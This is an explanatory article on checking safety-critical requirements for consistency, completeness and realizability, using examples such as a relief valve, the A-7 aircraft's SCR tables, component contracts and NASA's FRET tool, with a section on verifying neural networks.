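# Checking safety-critical engineering models for logical consistency, and the limits of such checks on neural networks

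## What a consistency check proves, and what a neural network is

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and proving things about the description. Engineers use them mostly in aircraft, railways, medical devices and cars, where a mistake could kill someone. Some of the most useful proofs come before anyone has built anything. A team lists what the system must do, and a program searches the list for contradictions and gaps. Neural networks now do some of the jobs that engineers used to spell out as rules, but they get their behaviour from training on examples and come without such a list.

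### Two rules and a valve

Take a pressurised tank with a relief valve, and two rules for the valve's controller:

1. If the pressure is above 8 bar, the valve shall be open.
2. If the outside temperature is below 5 °C, the valve shall be shut.

Both rules are sensible. Rule 1 is meant to keep the tank from bursting, and rule 2 to keep moisture from freezing in the open vent. But on a cold day with the pressure at 9 bar, no valve position satisfies both.

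| | Below 5 °C | 5 °C or warmer |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 8 bar** | open and shut at once | open |
| **8 bar or below** | shut | no rule applies |

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do, written so that a tool can check it. The two English sentences are nearly a specification already, but small errors can enter in the last step of translation. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine into logic several times and compared the results. Twelve of the 64 had translations that differed in meaning. In one of their examples, the permitted temperature range for the dialysis fluid is 33 to 40 °C, but it is unclear whether the range includes its end points.

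Requirements are *consistent* if at least one behaviour satisfies them all, so that they do not contradict one another. They are *complete* if they define a behaviour for every possible input. The valve rules are incomplete, as the bottom right-hand cell of the table shows. *Formal Methods in Requirements Engineering* (Lorch, Meng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 59 tools, uses a stronger definition of completeness, in which the requirements must cover all relevant behaviour. No program can check that unless someone first decides what is relevant. The survey also found that the aviation handbooks and guidance call for conflict-free requirements without clearly defining the properties they call for.

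The top left-hand cell looks like an inconsistency. Whether a tool will report it as one depends on how the engineer puts the question.

### The question as a formula

Write *p* for the pressure, *t* for the temperature and *v* for "the valve is open". The two rules become

(p > 8 ⇒ v) and (t < 5 ⇒ not v)

where the arrow means "implies". An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side false. Joining the rules with "and" gives their conjunction, and the requirements are consistent if some choice of values makes the whole conjunction true. Logicians call such a formula satisfiable.

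A *solver* is a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. SAT solvers work on variables that are either true or false; SMT solvers also handle arithmetic such as p > 8. If the constraints can all hold, the solver returns values that satisfy them. If they cannot, it returns "unsatisfiable", often with a small group of constraints that conflict, so the engineer does not have to read the rest. It may also return "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method cannot handle the formula.

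A solver will find the valve rules satisfiable as written, for example with a pressure of 6 bar, a temperature of 20 °C and the valve shut. Neither rule's condition holds in that case, so neither rule forbids anything. The rules are therefore consistent by the bare definition, but this doesn't show whether they conflict when both conditions hold.

Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, deals with this problem in requirements for automated vehicles. An if-then rule often passes the plain test trivially, thanks to some behaviour in which its condition never arises. Becker therefore asks whether the conditions of several rules can hold together and, if they can, whether the responses can hold together as well. The first half matters because some rules exclude each other on purpose. For the valve, this means adding "p > 8 and t < 5" to the conjunction.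 The formula then requires both *v* and not *v*, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". (Since the weather and not the controller sets the temperature, one could also ask whether the controller has a lawful response to every input it may meet, now and later. That is a stronger condition, called realizability.)

Becker tried the method on nine highway traffic rules. Checking every group of rules would have meant 2,304 cases, but the tool inferred most of the answers from earlier ones and passed only 467 to the solver. The run took about 80 seconds on a notebook computer. It found a rule that kept cars in the right-hand lane, so the lane-change rules never applied. Another conflict came from Becker's own translation of an overtaking rule into a formula, which made the forbidden manoeuvre the condition and the exception to the ban the response. A reported conflict could always be due to a fault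 in the requirement or in the formula, and someone who knows the subject has to determine which.

Passing a consistency check, then, can prove fairly little. The hemodialysis requirements in Hall and Eiers's study passed, but further queries to the solver showed that one requirement dealt with venous pressure falling below its lower limit, while another kept that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. As long as the second requirement holds, the situation in the first never arises. The engineers may have intended this, since a safeguard is meant for when something else fails. Hall and Eiers therefore treat the finding as a prompt for review, not an error.

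It is hard to say how often real requirements clash. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* reports a 2015 evaluation of four confidential sets of requirements from Honeywell, all of which were consistent. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) found 62 problems in 233 rules for systems such as care robots and inspection drones. The two results are not really comparable, because lawyers, ethicists and psychologists helped write the second group of rules, and Feng and colleagues also counted redundant rules, overly restrictive rules and rules that left a concern uncovered.

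### Agreeing, complying, and being right

Suppose the team gives priority to pressure. Rule 2 now applies only at 8 bar or below, and a new rule keeps the valve shut in mild weather at normal pressure. Each cell of the table now holds one instruction, so the requirements are consistent and cover every case.

Whether the design meets them is a separate matter. Say a programmer has set the controller to open the valve above 9 bar instead of 8. To check it against rule 1, one asks the solver for a case in which the design does what it does and the rule is broken:

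(v ⇔ p > 9) and p > 8 and not v

The double arrow means that *v* is true exactly when p > 9 is. The solver finds p = 8.5, where the rule requires an open valve but the controller keeps it shut. This is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates the property. With the threshold corrected to 8, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, which proves that no possible pressure breaks the rule. Testing a thousand pressures could not prove this, because there are infinitely many.

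Suppose the tank's welds fail at 7 bar. The requirements are consistent, the controller meets them, and both proofs are valid, but the tank still bursts because none of the formulas included the strength of the welds. In 1984, Barry Boehm distinguished verification ("am I building the product right?") from validation ("am I building the right product?"), in wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. NASA makes the same distinction in its template for verification and validation plans, between complying with the requirements and meeting the customers' expectations.

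*Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2010) uses "validation" more loosely than this, for a set of checks that includes logical consistency. The work concerned the European Train Control System, a common signalling and speed-control standard for Europe's railways. Its checks give some help in judging whether requirements are the right ones. An expert can describe a situation that ought to be possible, and the solver looks for a behaviour that fits both it and the requirements. If there is none, the requirements are too strict. The expert can also state a property that ought always to hold, and the solver looks for a behaviour that meets the requirements but breaks the property. If one exists, the requirements are too weak.

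The expert still has to think of the situation, though, and someone who forgot about the welds would not have thought to ask about 7 bar. Cimatti and colleagues concede that "correct requirements" has no precise definition, so requirements can't be proved correct. Formal proof can settle whether requirements agree with each other and whether a design meets them, but it can only help an expert judge whether they are the right requirements.

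### Sound and exact verifiers

A proof from a tool is only as reliable as the tool. A *sound verifier* never reports a property as proved when it is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. An *exact verifier*, given enough time, always either proves the property or refutes it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) surveys methods that are all sound, but not all exact. A sound tool that is not exact can still be very useful, as long as its user does not take "unknown" to mean that the property probably holds.

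The literature usually uses "complete" to mean "exact", which causes confusion. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), for example, a complete verifier verifies the property whenever it holds and otherwise returns a counterexample. This is unrelated to whether the requirements are complete, and such a verifier will run on a specification that omits many requirements. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also applies the word to formulas, calling an encoding of part of a network complete if it adds no behaviour that the part lacks.

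Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs, because anyone can check one by running the system on the offending input. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses this in its rules. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that causes it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Many verifiers reason about ideal real numbers, while the computer running the network rounds, so their proofs hold for the running network only up to rounding error. An input extremely close to the boundary can therefore fall on either side depending on the software.

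### Inside a network

A feed-forward neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The inputs might be the distance and speed of a nearby aircraft, and the outputs a score for each manoeuvre the pilot could make. In between are layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In the networks that people most often try to verify, that function is *ReLU*, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The whole layer is

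y = ReLU(Ax + b)

Here *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *A* a table of weights with one row for each unit, *b* the list of biases and *y* the list going out. Written for a single unit *i* with *m* inputs, this is

yᵢ = max(0, aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₘxₘ + bᵢ)

The next layer takes *y* as its input, and so on. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU so that the outputs can be negative. Without any ReLUs, the network would be equivalent to one linear formula, however many layers it had.

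Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to read. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For inputs 3 and 2, this gives 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference if x₁ is larger, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. A person could have chosen these weights for that purpose.

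A network usually gets its weights through training, which starts from arbitrary weights and a collection of examples, each an input paired with the desired output. An algorithm runs the network on some examples, measures the error in the outputs, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The designer chooses the examples, the number of layers and the measure of error, but not the resulting weights.

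Bollig presents a second network of the same shape as the readable one, with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and remarks that what it computes is less clear. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. The output is close to the larger input in these three cases, but for −5 and −3 the network returns 0.07. All three sums are negative, so the ReLUs turn them into zeros and only the final bias remains. One could not have predicted this from the first three results. Whether it is a fault depends on what the network is for, which cannot be determined from the weights.

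A solver can check such a network much as it checks the valve controller. If *z* is a unit's sum before the ReLU and *y* its output, then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Writing these conditions for every unit turns the network into a formula. One can then add the negation of a desired property and have the solver search for a counterexample. The verification competition uses this method. Its specification files describe a violation, and "unsatisfiable" counts as a proof that none exists.

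So one can at least ask whether a network meets a requirement, provided somebody has written the requirement. The network is thirteen numbers in Bollig's example and often millions in practice, and it contains no rules that could conflict. For the valve, a team could show that the rules did not conflict, that they covered every case and that the controller followed them. How much of this can a team still show when the behaviour is learned rather than written?

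## The A-7 aircraft: finding gaps and conflicts in requirements tables

The valve rules fit into a table with four cells, so the empty one is easy to spot. The requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft, were also written as tables, but one was more than 14 pages long. Two teams of experts reviewed the 1992 edition of the document before it was published. A program later found dozens of gaps and conflicts that both teams had missed, in about four minutes.

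The tables are part of Software Cost Reduction (SCR), a method that dates from 1978 and that the US Naval Research Laboratory has developed since. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes the program and its trial on the A-7. By then engineers had also used the method for other systems, including the shutdown system of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) reports that the largest application was Lockheed's C-130J aircraft, whose requirements filled more than 1,000 tables.

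### A reactor in three tables

An SCR specification starts from two kinds of quantities outside the computer. The system measures *monitored variables* and sets *controlled variables*. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw explain the method with a simplified safety system for a nuclear reactor, which injects coolant into the core when the water pressure falls too low. The system monitors the pressure, a whole number from 0 to 2000, and two switches. The operator can stop the injection with the Block switch and lift the block with the Reset switch. The only controlled variable is the injection, which is on or off.

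SCR names long expressions to avoid repeating them throughout the description of a large system, although the injection rule could be written directly in terms of pressure and switches. A *mode* is a named set of situations, such as "the pressure is too low", and the system is always in exactly one mode of each group. A *term* is an auxiliary variable, such as Overridden, which is true while the operator's block is in force.

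Three kinds of table then define everything that is not an input. A *mode transition table* lists the events that move the system from one mode to another. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer (1999), in *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction*, set the two pressure thresholds at 900 and 1000, which gives:

| Old mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| TooLow | pressure rises to 900 or more | Permitted |
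| Permitted | pressure rises to 1000 or more | High |
| Permitted | pressure falls below 900 | TooLow |
| High | pressure falls below 1000 | Permitted |

An *event table* gives the events that change a variable. This is the one for Overridden:

| Mode | Overridden becomes true | Overridden becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| High | never | when the system enters High |
| TooLow or Permitted | when Block goes on while Reset is off | when the system enters this pair of modes, or when Reset goes on |

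A *condition table* makes a variable depend on how things stand at the moment, not on what has just changed. The one for the injection is short:

| Mode | Injection off | Injection on |
|---|---|---|
| High or Permitted | always | never |
| TooLow | Overridden | not Overridden |

### Coverage and disjointness

Take one row of a condition table and call its conditions c₁ to cₚ, one for each column. The row has to pass two checks:

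Coverage: (c₁ or c₂ or … or cₚ) is true in every state

Disjointness: (cⱼ and cₖ) is false in every state, for any two different columns j and k

The TooLow row of the injection table passes both, because "Overridden or not Overridden" is always true and "Overridden and not Overridden" never is.

A table that passes is a *total function*, which means it assigns exactly one value to every possible input. In any state of the system, the mode determines the row, because each mode appears in the table once. At least one condition in that row is true by coverage, and at most one is true by disjointness. Exactly one column therefore applies, and it gives the variable its value.

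Coverage is thus the completeness of requirements, applied to one variable at a time. Disjointness is stricter than consistency. The two valve rules counted as consistent, but they would fail a disjointness check, which requires that no two cells apply in the same situation.

Event tables and mode transition tables need only disjointness. If none of the events in a row occurs, the variable keeps its old value, so these tables have no undefined cases. This convention keeps the tables short, but if an engineer forgets an event, the checker cannot report a gap, because the omission means "no change".

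### A switch with two outcomes

The paper includes faulty versions of its own tables. In one, the TooLow row of the injection table has the condition "Overridden" in both columns. The row fails both checks because the injection should be both on and off when the override is in force, and the table gives no value when it isn't.

The faulty event table is harder to judge by eye. Its second row sets Overridden to true when Block goes on while Reset is off, as before. It sets Overridden to false when Block goes on or Reset goes on. To test the row, write *B* for "Block is on" and *R* for "Reset is on", with a prime for the state just after the event. "Block goes on" becomes "not B and B′". The two cells are

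true: not B and B′ and not R

false: (not B and B′) or (not R and R′)

Joining them with "and" and multiplying out gives

(not B and B′ and not R) or (not B and B′ and not R and R′)

The second bracket requires both switches to move in the same step, but SCR assumes that only one monitored variable changes at a time, so that bracket is false. The first bracket describes an ordinary event. If the operator turns Block on while the pressure is in TooLow or Permitted and Reset is off, Overridden may become either true or false. Two programmers could both follow this table and build systems that do opposite things when the operator tries to stop the injection.

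The program does this kind of calculation for every pair of cells in a row. Before that, it runs simpler checks, such as whether every variable has a type and an initial value, whether the system can reach every mode, and whether any two variables are defined in terms of each other.

### What the program found in the A-7 document

The A-7's flight program consisted of more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. Heitmeyer and her co-authors ran their checker on the 1992 edition of the program's requirements, which already corrected several errors in the original. In the first experiment, they checked 36 condition tables with a total of 98 rows for coverage and disjointness. The checker raised 19 alarms, and 17 of them, spread over 11 tables, were real errors.

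All 17 were gaps. Nine came from one variable, Slewing, which could take three values although the tables covered only two. Another three arose because a revision divided steering into four phases instead of three, but nobody updated all the tables. Heitmeyer and colleagues have a good explanation for why reviewers caught the conflicts in these tables but not the gaps. Two overlapping conditions appear side by side in the same row, but to notice a missing case, the reader has to know every value the variable can take, and the document listed those values elsewhere or not at all.

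The second experiment covered the three mode transition tables, which together have 48 modes and 700 rows. The program reported 57 disjointness errors, 54 of them in the table for the weapons modes. Many of the conflicts in that table were already in the prose documents it was based on. One of the other three errors occurs when the aircraft is navigating in Inertial mode, at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees, and the Doppler system comes up. If nobody has entered the present position and two further conditions hold, one row sends the system to Airborne Alignment and another sends it to Doppler Inertial.

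The figure of 57 is less certain than the figure of 17. Heitmeyer and colleagues checked the condition-table alarms and discarded two, but for the transition tables they say only that many of the 57 are undoubtedly errors and a few probably are not, because the event involved may be impossible. The 1998 paper repeats both numbers without that reservation. Neither paper traces an error into the software that flew, so the experiments show how much careful reviewers overlook in a document, but not what the consequences would have been.

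The reviewers were qualified. One team consisted of computer scientists from the Naval Research Laboratory, including Labaw, who later helped write the checker. The other came from the Naval Air Warfare Center and maintained the flight program.

### Why it took four minutes

The analysis took 245 seconds on a mid-1990s workstation: 45 for syntax and types, 30 for the condition tables and 170 for the transition tables. In the worst case, the time to decide whether a logical formula is always true grows exponentially with the formula's length, but the formulas here were short because the modes had divided up the problem.

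Seven hundred rows form 244,650 pairs, but two rows can conflict only if they start from the same mode and lead to different ones, which left 4,319 pairs to examine. More than half were trivial, and 1,691 went to the part of the program that does the logic. A pair involved about six conditions on average and never more than 18. Coverage can also be checked in small pieces, because the program can check each row of a condition table separately.

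A *model checker* instead explores the states that the system can reach, one after another. Even for the toy reactor, Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer found that the model checker Spin went through 459,084 states, mostly because it treated every pressure reading as a different situation. After they replaced the readings with the three modes, 160 states were left.

Small checks also make errors easy to find. When a row fails, the program shows the row, a concrete state in which the problem arises, and either the conflicting entries or the missing case. Tablewise, a checker from the same period for tables without modes, needed a separate analysis to identify missing cases.

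The human effort saved may matter more than the computing time. Certifying the Darlington shutdown system cost over 40 million US dollars, and reviewers there checked tables for coverage and disjointness by hand, in documents that weighed 40 kilograms. David Parnas, one of the originators of the method, complained that this work distracted them from the harder questions about safety. Automated tools have also found errors in the requirements of systems other than the A-7. A tool similar to the one used on the A-7 found errors that an extensive manual review had missed in the requirements for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system of airliners. Engineers at Rockwell-Collins used the SCR editor, checker and simulator to find 24 errors in the requirements of an example flight guidance system.

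### False alarms and arithmetic

Two of the 19 condition-table alarms were false because the program lacked a fact about the aircraft. Both involved a three-valued variable that described the combined settings of two input devices, and the researchers had to confirm by hand that the rows were correct.

Sometimes the missing fact is arithmetical. Two rows in the reactor's mode transition table start from Permitted, and they would conflict if a single change could take the pressure both to 1000 or more and below 900. This is obviously impossible, but the specification calls the thresholds Permit and Low, so the proof depends on the assumption that Permit is larger. No algorithm can settle every such question for arithmetic in general, so the Naval Research Laboratory worked on the classes of formulas that a program can decide and expected to ask the user about the rest.

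The method also makes some simplifications. It treats continuous quantities as changing in steps, and it describes an ideal system that responds instantly and measures exactly, so engineers have to specify timing and accuracy separately. It counts every free choice as an error, although a requirement may leave a choice open on purpose. Heitmeyer and colleagues accept this because specifications without free choices are much easier to analyse.

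### A table can be consistent and unsafe

The correct version of the reactor tables shown earlier passes all the checks. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer then asked whether the tables had four properties that one might expect of such a system. Two of the properties held. A third, that the injection is on whenever Block is off and the pressure is too low, failed, as did a related one about the moment when the pressure becomes too low.

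The failure can begin with the pressure at 950, which is Permitted, and Reset off. The operator turns Block on, which makes Overridden true, and then turns Block off. The table has no entry for this second event, so Overridden stays true. Later the pressure falls below 900. Overridden still stays true, because it becomes false when the system enters the pair "TooLow or Permitted", and the system was already in that pair. The injection therefore stays off, even though the pressure is too low and the Block switch is in its normal position.

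This may be intentional. In the prose description, the operator lifts a block with the Reset switch, so the designers may have wanted an override that outlasts the Block switch. If so, the expected properties were too strong. The coverage and disjointness checks can't settle this, because they establish only that the table gives one answer in every case, not whether "off" is the right answer here.

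*Verifying SCR Requirements Specifications Using State Exploration* (Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer, 1997), an earlier paper on the same example, illustrates this. It has the same event table, but the formula derived from the table makes Overridden false whenever the system enters TooLow, even from Permitted. Under that formula, the reactor in the example would get its coolant. A list of assignments elsewhere in the paper follows the other reading, so the difference is probably a slip. But both versions define Overridden in every case, and both would pass.

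To find dangers like this, someone has to define "safe" and check the tables against that definition. The 1998 paper did this for a real weapons control panel that operators use to prepare a launch. The contractor's document described 258 variables and was unusually precise. The consistency checker found type errors, a few missing cases and many mismatched variable names, most of which the researchers corrected. They then turned to a safety property from the document, that a vent valve should open only if at least one of two pressure sensors reads between 7.7 and 15.3 psi.

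The full specification had infinitely many states, so the researchers kept only the 55 variables that could affect the property and replaced exact pressures with intervals. In under 30 seconds, Spin found a run of five events after which the valve opened even though both sensors gave dangerous readings. The researchers replayed the run on the full specification, and safety engineers who knew the panel confirmed the violation. The work took one person slightly more than a week.

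The safety property can be wrong too. Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer tested a simplified specification of an attack aircraft's bomb release against the rule that the aircraft should not drop a bomb unless the pilot has pressed "release enable". The specification still broke this rule after they had corrected its known errors. They discussed this with the specification's author, then kept the tables and rewrote the rule to describe the change from one moment to the next instead of a single moment.

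### The same checks in current tools

Engineers no longer need a research prototype to check simple requirements tables. Simulink, a widely used program for modelling and simulating control systems, has a Requirements Table block in which each row pairs a precondition with a postcondition. Since a 2022 release, Simulink has been able to check these tables for completeness and consistency, as long as the requirements do not constrain behaviour over time.

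Menghi, Balai and colleagues, in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, extended the checks in 2024 to requirements that refer to earlier values. Four of the five authors work for MathWorks, the company that makes Simulink. Their introductory example, which they do not mean to be realistic, has three rules for a car:

| Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|
| throttle above 0 | speed = previous speed + throttle |
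| previous speed = 160 | speed below 160 |
| throttle below 0 | speed below previous speed |

With the throttle at 0 and a previous speed of 100, no rule applies. With the throttle at 5 and a previous speed of 160, the first rule requires a speed of 165 and the second forbids it. Overlapping preconditions do not always cause a conflict in this table, however. If the throttle is negative and the previous speed is 160, the second and third rules both apply, and any lower speed satisfies both. A tool checking the Simulink table therefore has to compare postconditions as well as preconditions, whereas an SCR check can compare the conditions alone because each column stands for a different value.

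The check must also establish whether the car can reach 160. It can, for example from 140 with the throttle at 20, but in general answering this requires searching through sequences of steps. Menghi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide completeness and consistency for all tables of this kind. Their tool, Theano, translates a table into formulas for an SMT solver in eight different ways, some of which cover only a fixed number of steps. They tried it on 160 tables with a limit of two hours. Given enough steps, it determined whether each table was complete. It also detected the inconsistent tables, but it could not confirm within the time limit that any table was consistent.

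For a table of this kind, then, an engineer may be able to confirm a conflict but not prove that there is none. SCR avoids much of this difficulty by requiring each table to specify the next value exactly. Rules like "the speed must fall" only narrow the choice, and a value that the rules allow now may leave no allowed value at the next step. Realizability checks look for this problem.

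## Component contracts: requirements that agree but cannot all be met

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate software architecture course in which six teams of four students specified the control software of a microwave oven. The software had two components, one for the heating element and one for the display panel. Each team wrote requirements for both components and used an analysis tool called AGREE to prove that these ensured three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six teams completed the proof, but only one had written component requirements that could be implemented.

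One team required the number of seconds left to decrease while the oven is cooking. It also required the number to stay the same if the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button. With a prime again marking the new value, the team's formulas were

cooking′ ⇒ seconds′ ≤ seconds − 1

(no digit pressed and keypad enabled) ⇒ seconds′ = seconds

When the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and nobody touches the keypad, the requirements force the number both to fall and to stay the same. AGREE's existing consistency check passed these requirements because they do not conflict whenever the oven is not cooking.

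The safety proof succeeded for a related reason. It assumes the component requirements and shows that every behaviour satisfying them is safe. When the two rules clash, no behaviour satisfies them, so there can be no counterexample. Gacek and colleagues warn that engineers trying to complete such a proof may even change the component requirements until nobody can build the component. They also found faulty component requirements in two of their own large projects.

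### Some input or every input

A *contract* pairs what a component assumes about its inputs with what it guarantees about its outputs. Write *x* for the inputs, *y* for the outputs, A(x) for the assumption and G(x, y) for the guarantee. For a single step, the two properties are

Consistency: ∃x ∃y G(x, y)

Realizability: ∀x (A(x) ⇒ ∃y G(x, y))

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A consistent contract has at least one input for which some output meets the guarantee. In a realizable contract, every permitted input has such an output. The difference matters because the component chooses only its outputs, while the environment chooses the inputs.

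Suppose a lamp *y* has two switches, *a* and *b*, and two rules: if *a* is on, the lamp is on, and if *b* is on, the lamp is off.

| Switch a | Switch b | Lamp states that meet both rules |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | on or off |
| on | off | on |
| off | on | off |
| on | on | none |

Any of the first three rows is enough to make the rules consistent, but the last row makes them unrealizable. Giving one switch priority would repair the rules, as would assuming that the environment never turns both on. This assumption removes the last row from the check, but someone then has to make sure it is true, for example by adding it to the guarantee of the component that operates the switches.

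### Looking more than one step ahead

A component may have a permitted response to the next input but later reach a point where it has none. Suppose a counter must fall by one at every step and never go below zero. If it starts at 1,000, it can obey both rules for 1,000 steps, but then it is at 0 and has no permitted next value.

Gacek and colleagues therefore define a state as *viable* if the component can keep responding from there forever:

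Viable(s) = ∀i (A(s, i) ⇒ ∃s′ (G(s, i, s′) and Viable(s′)))

Here *s* is the current state, *i* the next input and *s′* the state after the response, including the outputs. The definition is recursive, since a state is viable when every permitted input has a response that leads to another viable state. The component can therefore keep responding to permitted inputs indefinitely. A contract is realizable exactly when it permits at least one viable starting state.

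No algorithm can decide this for all contracts with unbounded numbers. The one that Gacek and colleagues built starts with n = 0 and works as follows:

1. **Base check.** Consider all runs of *n* steps that begin in a permitted starting state and obey the contract. If one of them ends in a state where some permitted input has no response, report "unrealizable" and show the run.
2. **Extend check.** Ask the same about runs of *n* steps that begin in any state at all, including states that the component may never reach. If every run can continue, report "realizable".
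3. Otherwise, increase *n* by one and repeat, up to a time limit or a maximum of 200 steps.

A "realizable" result is proved by a form of induction. The base checks show that no run gets stuck early on. The extend check shows that any run of *n* steps can go one step further. The last *n* steps of that longer run are also a run of *n* steps, so it can be extended again. For the lamp, the base check fails at n = 0 when both switches are on. With the assumption added, both checks pass at n = 0.

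An "unrealizable" result is less certain because the base check rejects a contract if any permitted run gets stuck, even though the component needs only one way of responding that never gets stuck. For example, a component may be allowed to set a number to any value but have no permitted move once the number is 0. It could choose 1 and keep it forever, but the tool will find a run that goes to 0 and report a failure. An exact base check would avoid this, but its formula alternates between "for every input" and "there is a response" at each step, which solvers handle badly.

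Gacek and colleagues tried the faster check on 20 components from three systems. It reported 11 as realizable and 7 as unrealizable, each in under two seconds, and timed out on the other 2 after 1,000 seconds. They confirmed all seven unrealizable results by hand. Four of those seven were the students' display controllers. The two components that timed out were also display controllers, although the paper also discusses a counterexample for one of them.

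### A failed data link and an infusion pump

Another of the seven came from a flight control system for a NASA aircraft simulation, in which four redundant computers check each other. One component, which sets the strength, or gain, of the signals to the actuators, had 17 requirements in English. If the data link between the computers has failed, the component has to set the gain to 1. If the link reports that the component itself has failed, it has to set the gain to 0. The component cannot meet both requirements when a failed link reports that the component has failed. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalized them had noticed this conflict. Gacek and colleagues propose adding the assumption that a failed link makes no such report. This makes the contract realizable, but whether the assumption holds in practice depends on the hardware.

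In a pump that gives patients painkillers, five of the six components were realizable. The exception was the infusion manager, which had to set the flow to zero in its first two modes. The prose requirement for a severe alarm limited the flow to at most the small rate that keeps the vein open, but the formula set it to exactly that rate, which may be above zero. Gacek and colleagues concluded that the zero-flow and alarm requirements conflict if the alarm sounds in one of the first two modes.

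Researchers at NASA later examined the same component with the open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which several NASA projects use, and found that this explanation was incomplete. The pump controls its own mode, so it could satisfy both requirements by never entering the first two modes. The conflict arises only with a third requirement, which forces the pump into one of these modes for certain inputs. The researchers had split the original 12 requirements into 26, and FRET found eight minimal conflicts among them. A minimal conflict is a group of requirements that is unrealizable as a whole but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed.

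Engineers write requirements for FRET in a restricted English with fixed places for the condition, component, timing and response. The tool translates each sentence into logic using a template. It also divides the requirements into groups that share no outputs, so it can check each group separately. For 13 requirements of a simplified autopilot, taken from a set of Lockheed Martin challenge problems, it formed three groups and reported that two were unrealizable. One of these two contained four minimal conflicts.

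Since the raw results are hard to read, FRET displays them in a circular diagram. The requirements lie along one arc and the conflicts along another. Coloured lines connect each requirement to the conflicts it is part of. When the user selects a conflict, the tool hides the others, moves the requirements involved to the top of a table and shows a sequence of inputs that leads to the conflict. The user can then replay the sequence in a simulator and change the inputs to find other ways of causing the same conflict.

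### Requirements whose trigger never occurs

A pump that avoids two of its modes satisfies the rules for those modes *vacuously*, because their conditions never arise. Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues, in *Automated SMT-based Consistency Checking of Industrial Critical Requirements*, give an example with a system that is always in exactly one of two modes:

- If event P occurs, the system enters mode 1 and stays there for 5 time units.
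- Event R is always followed immediately by event Q.
- If event Q occurs, the system switches to mode 2 within 2 time units.

A system satisfies all three requirements if none of these events ever occurs. But if the events occur together, the system would have to be in both modes at once at some point in the next two time units.

A realizability check would detect this if the events are inputs, because the component can't prevent them. It doesn't help if the component controls the trigger. The NASA researchers found this problem while testing FRET on 11 requirements for an aircraft that hovers on rotors and cruises on wings. FRET had found the original requirements realizable in about 8 seconds. The researchers then changed one requirement so that the aircraft had to fly faster than 30 knots while hovering, and left out the requirement that it start in hover mode. To their surprise, FRET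 still reported "realizable", because the aircraft could meet the requirements by never hovering. Once they put the starting requirement back, FRET detected the conflict.

### Conflicts that depend on timing

Other conflicts arise only after certain sequences of events. Becker (2019), in *Analyzing Consistency of Formal Requirements*, uses a car's indicators as an example:

1. If the driver pushes the lever down for less than half a second, the left indicator blinks for 3 seconds.
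2. If the driver pushes it up for less than half a second, the right indicator blinks for 3 seconds.
3. If the driver holds the lever down for half a second or longer, the left indicator blinks until the lever leaves that position.
4. If the driver holds it up for half a second or longer, the right indicator blinks until the lever leaves that position.
5. The left and right indicators never blink together.

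A driver who taps left, waits for more than three seconds and then taps right causes no problem. This one run triggers rules 1 and 2 and satisfies them both, so a check that looks for a single good run will pass. If *t₁* and *t₂* are the times at which the driver completes the two taps, the rules conflict when

−3 s ≤ t₁ − t₂ ≤ 3 s

In 2011, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski introduced a stricter test called rt-consistency ("rt" for "real-time"). Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) describe it as requiring that any finite run that has not yet violated a requirement have some continuation that satisfies them all. The indicator requirements fail this test. If the driver taps left and moves the lever up one second later, no rule has been broken yet. But rule 2 or rule 4, depending on how long the driver holds the lever, will require the right indicator to blink within half a second. The left indicator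 must keep blinking for longer than that, so at least one rule will be broken.

Rt-consistency is still weaker than realizability, because the inputs in the continuation can be chosen to avoid a conflict. The requirements for the lamp with two switches are rt-consistent, since any run can continue with both switches off, but no response satisfies them when both are on.

Becker considered a full realizability check impractical for real projects and proposed a faster check that compares two requirements at a time. It calculates the critical delay between their triggers and looks for a run with that delay. It found three conflicting pairs among the indicator rules, taking several seconds per pair. A variant that Becker had not yet proved correct checked 16 industrial requirements in 80 seconds. The method can miss conflicts that arise only when three or more requirements are triggered.

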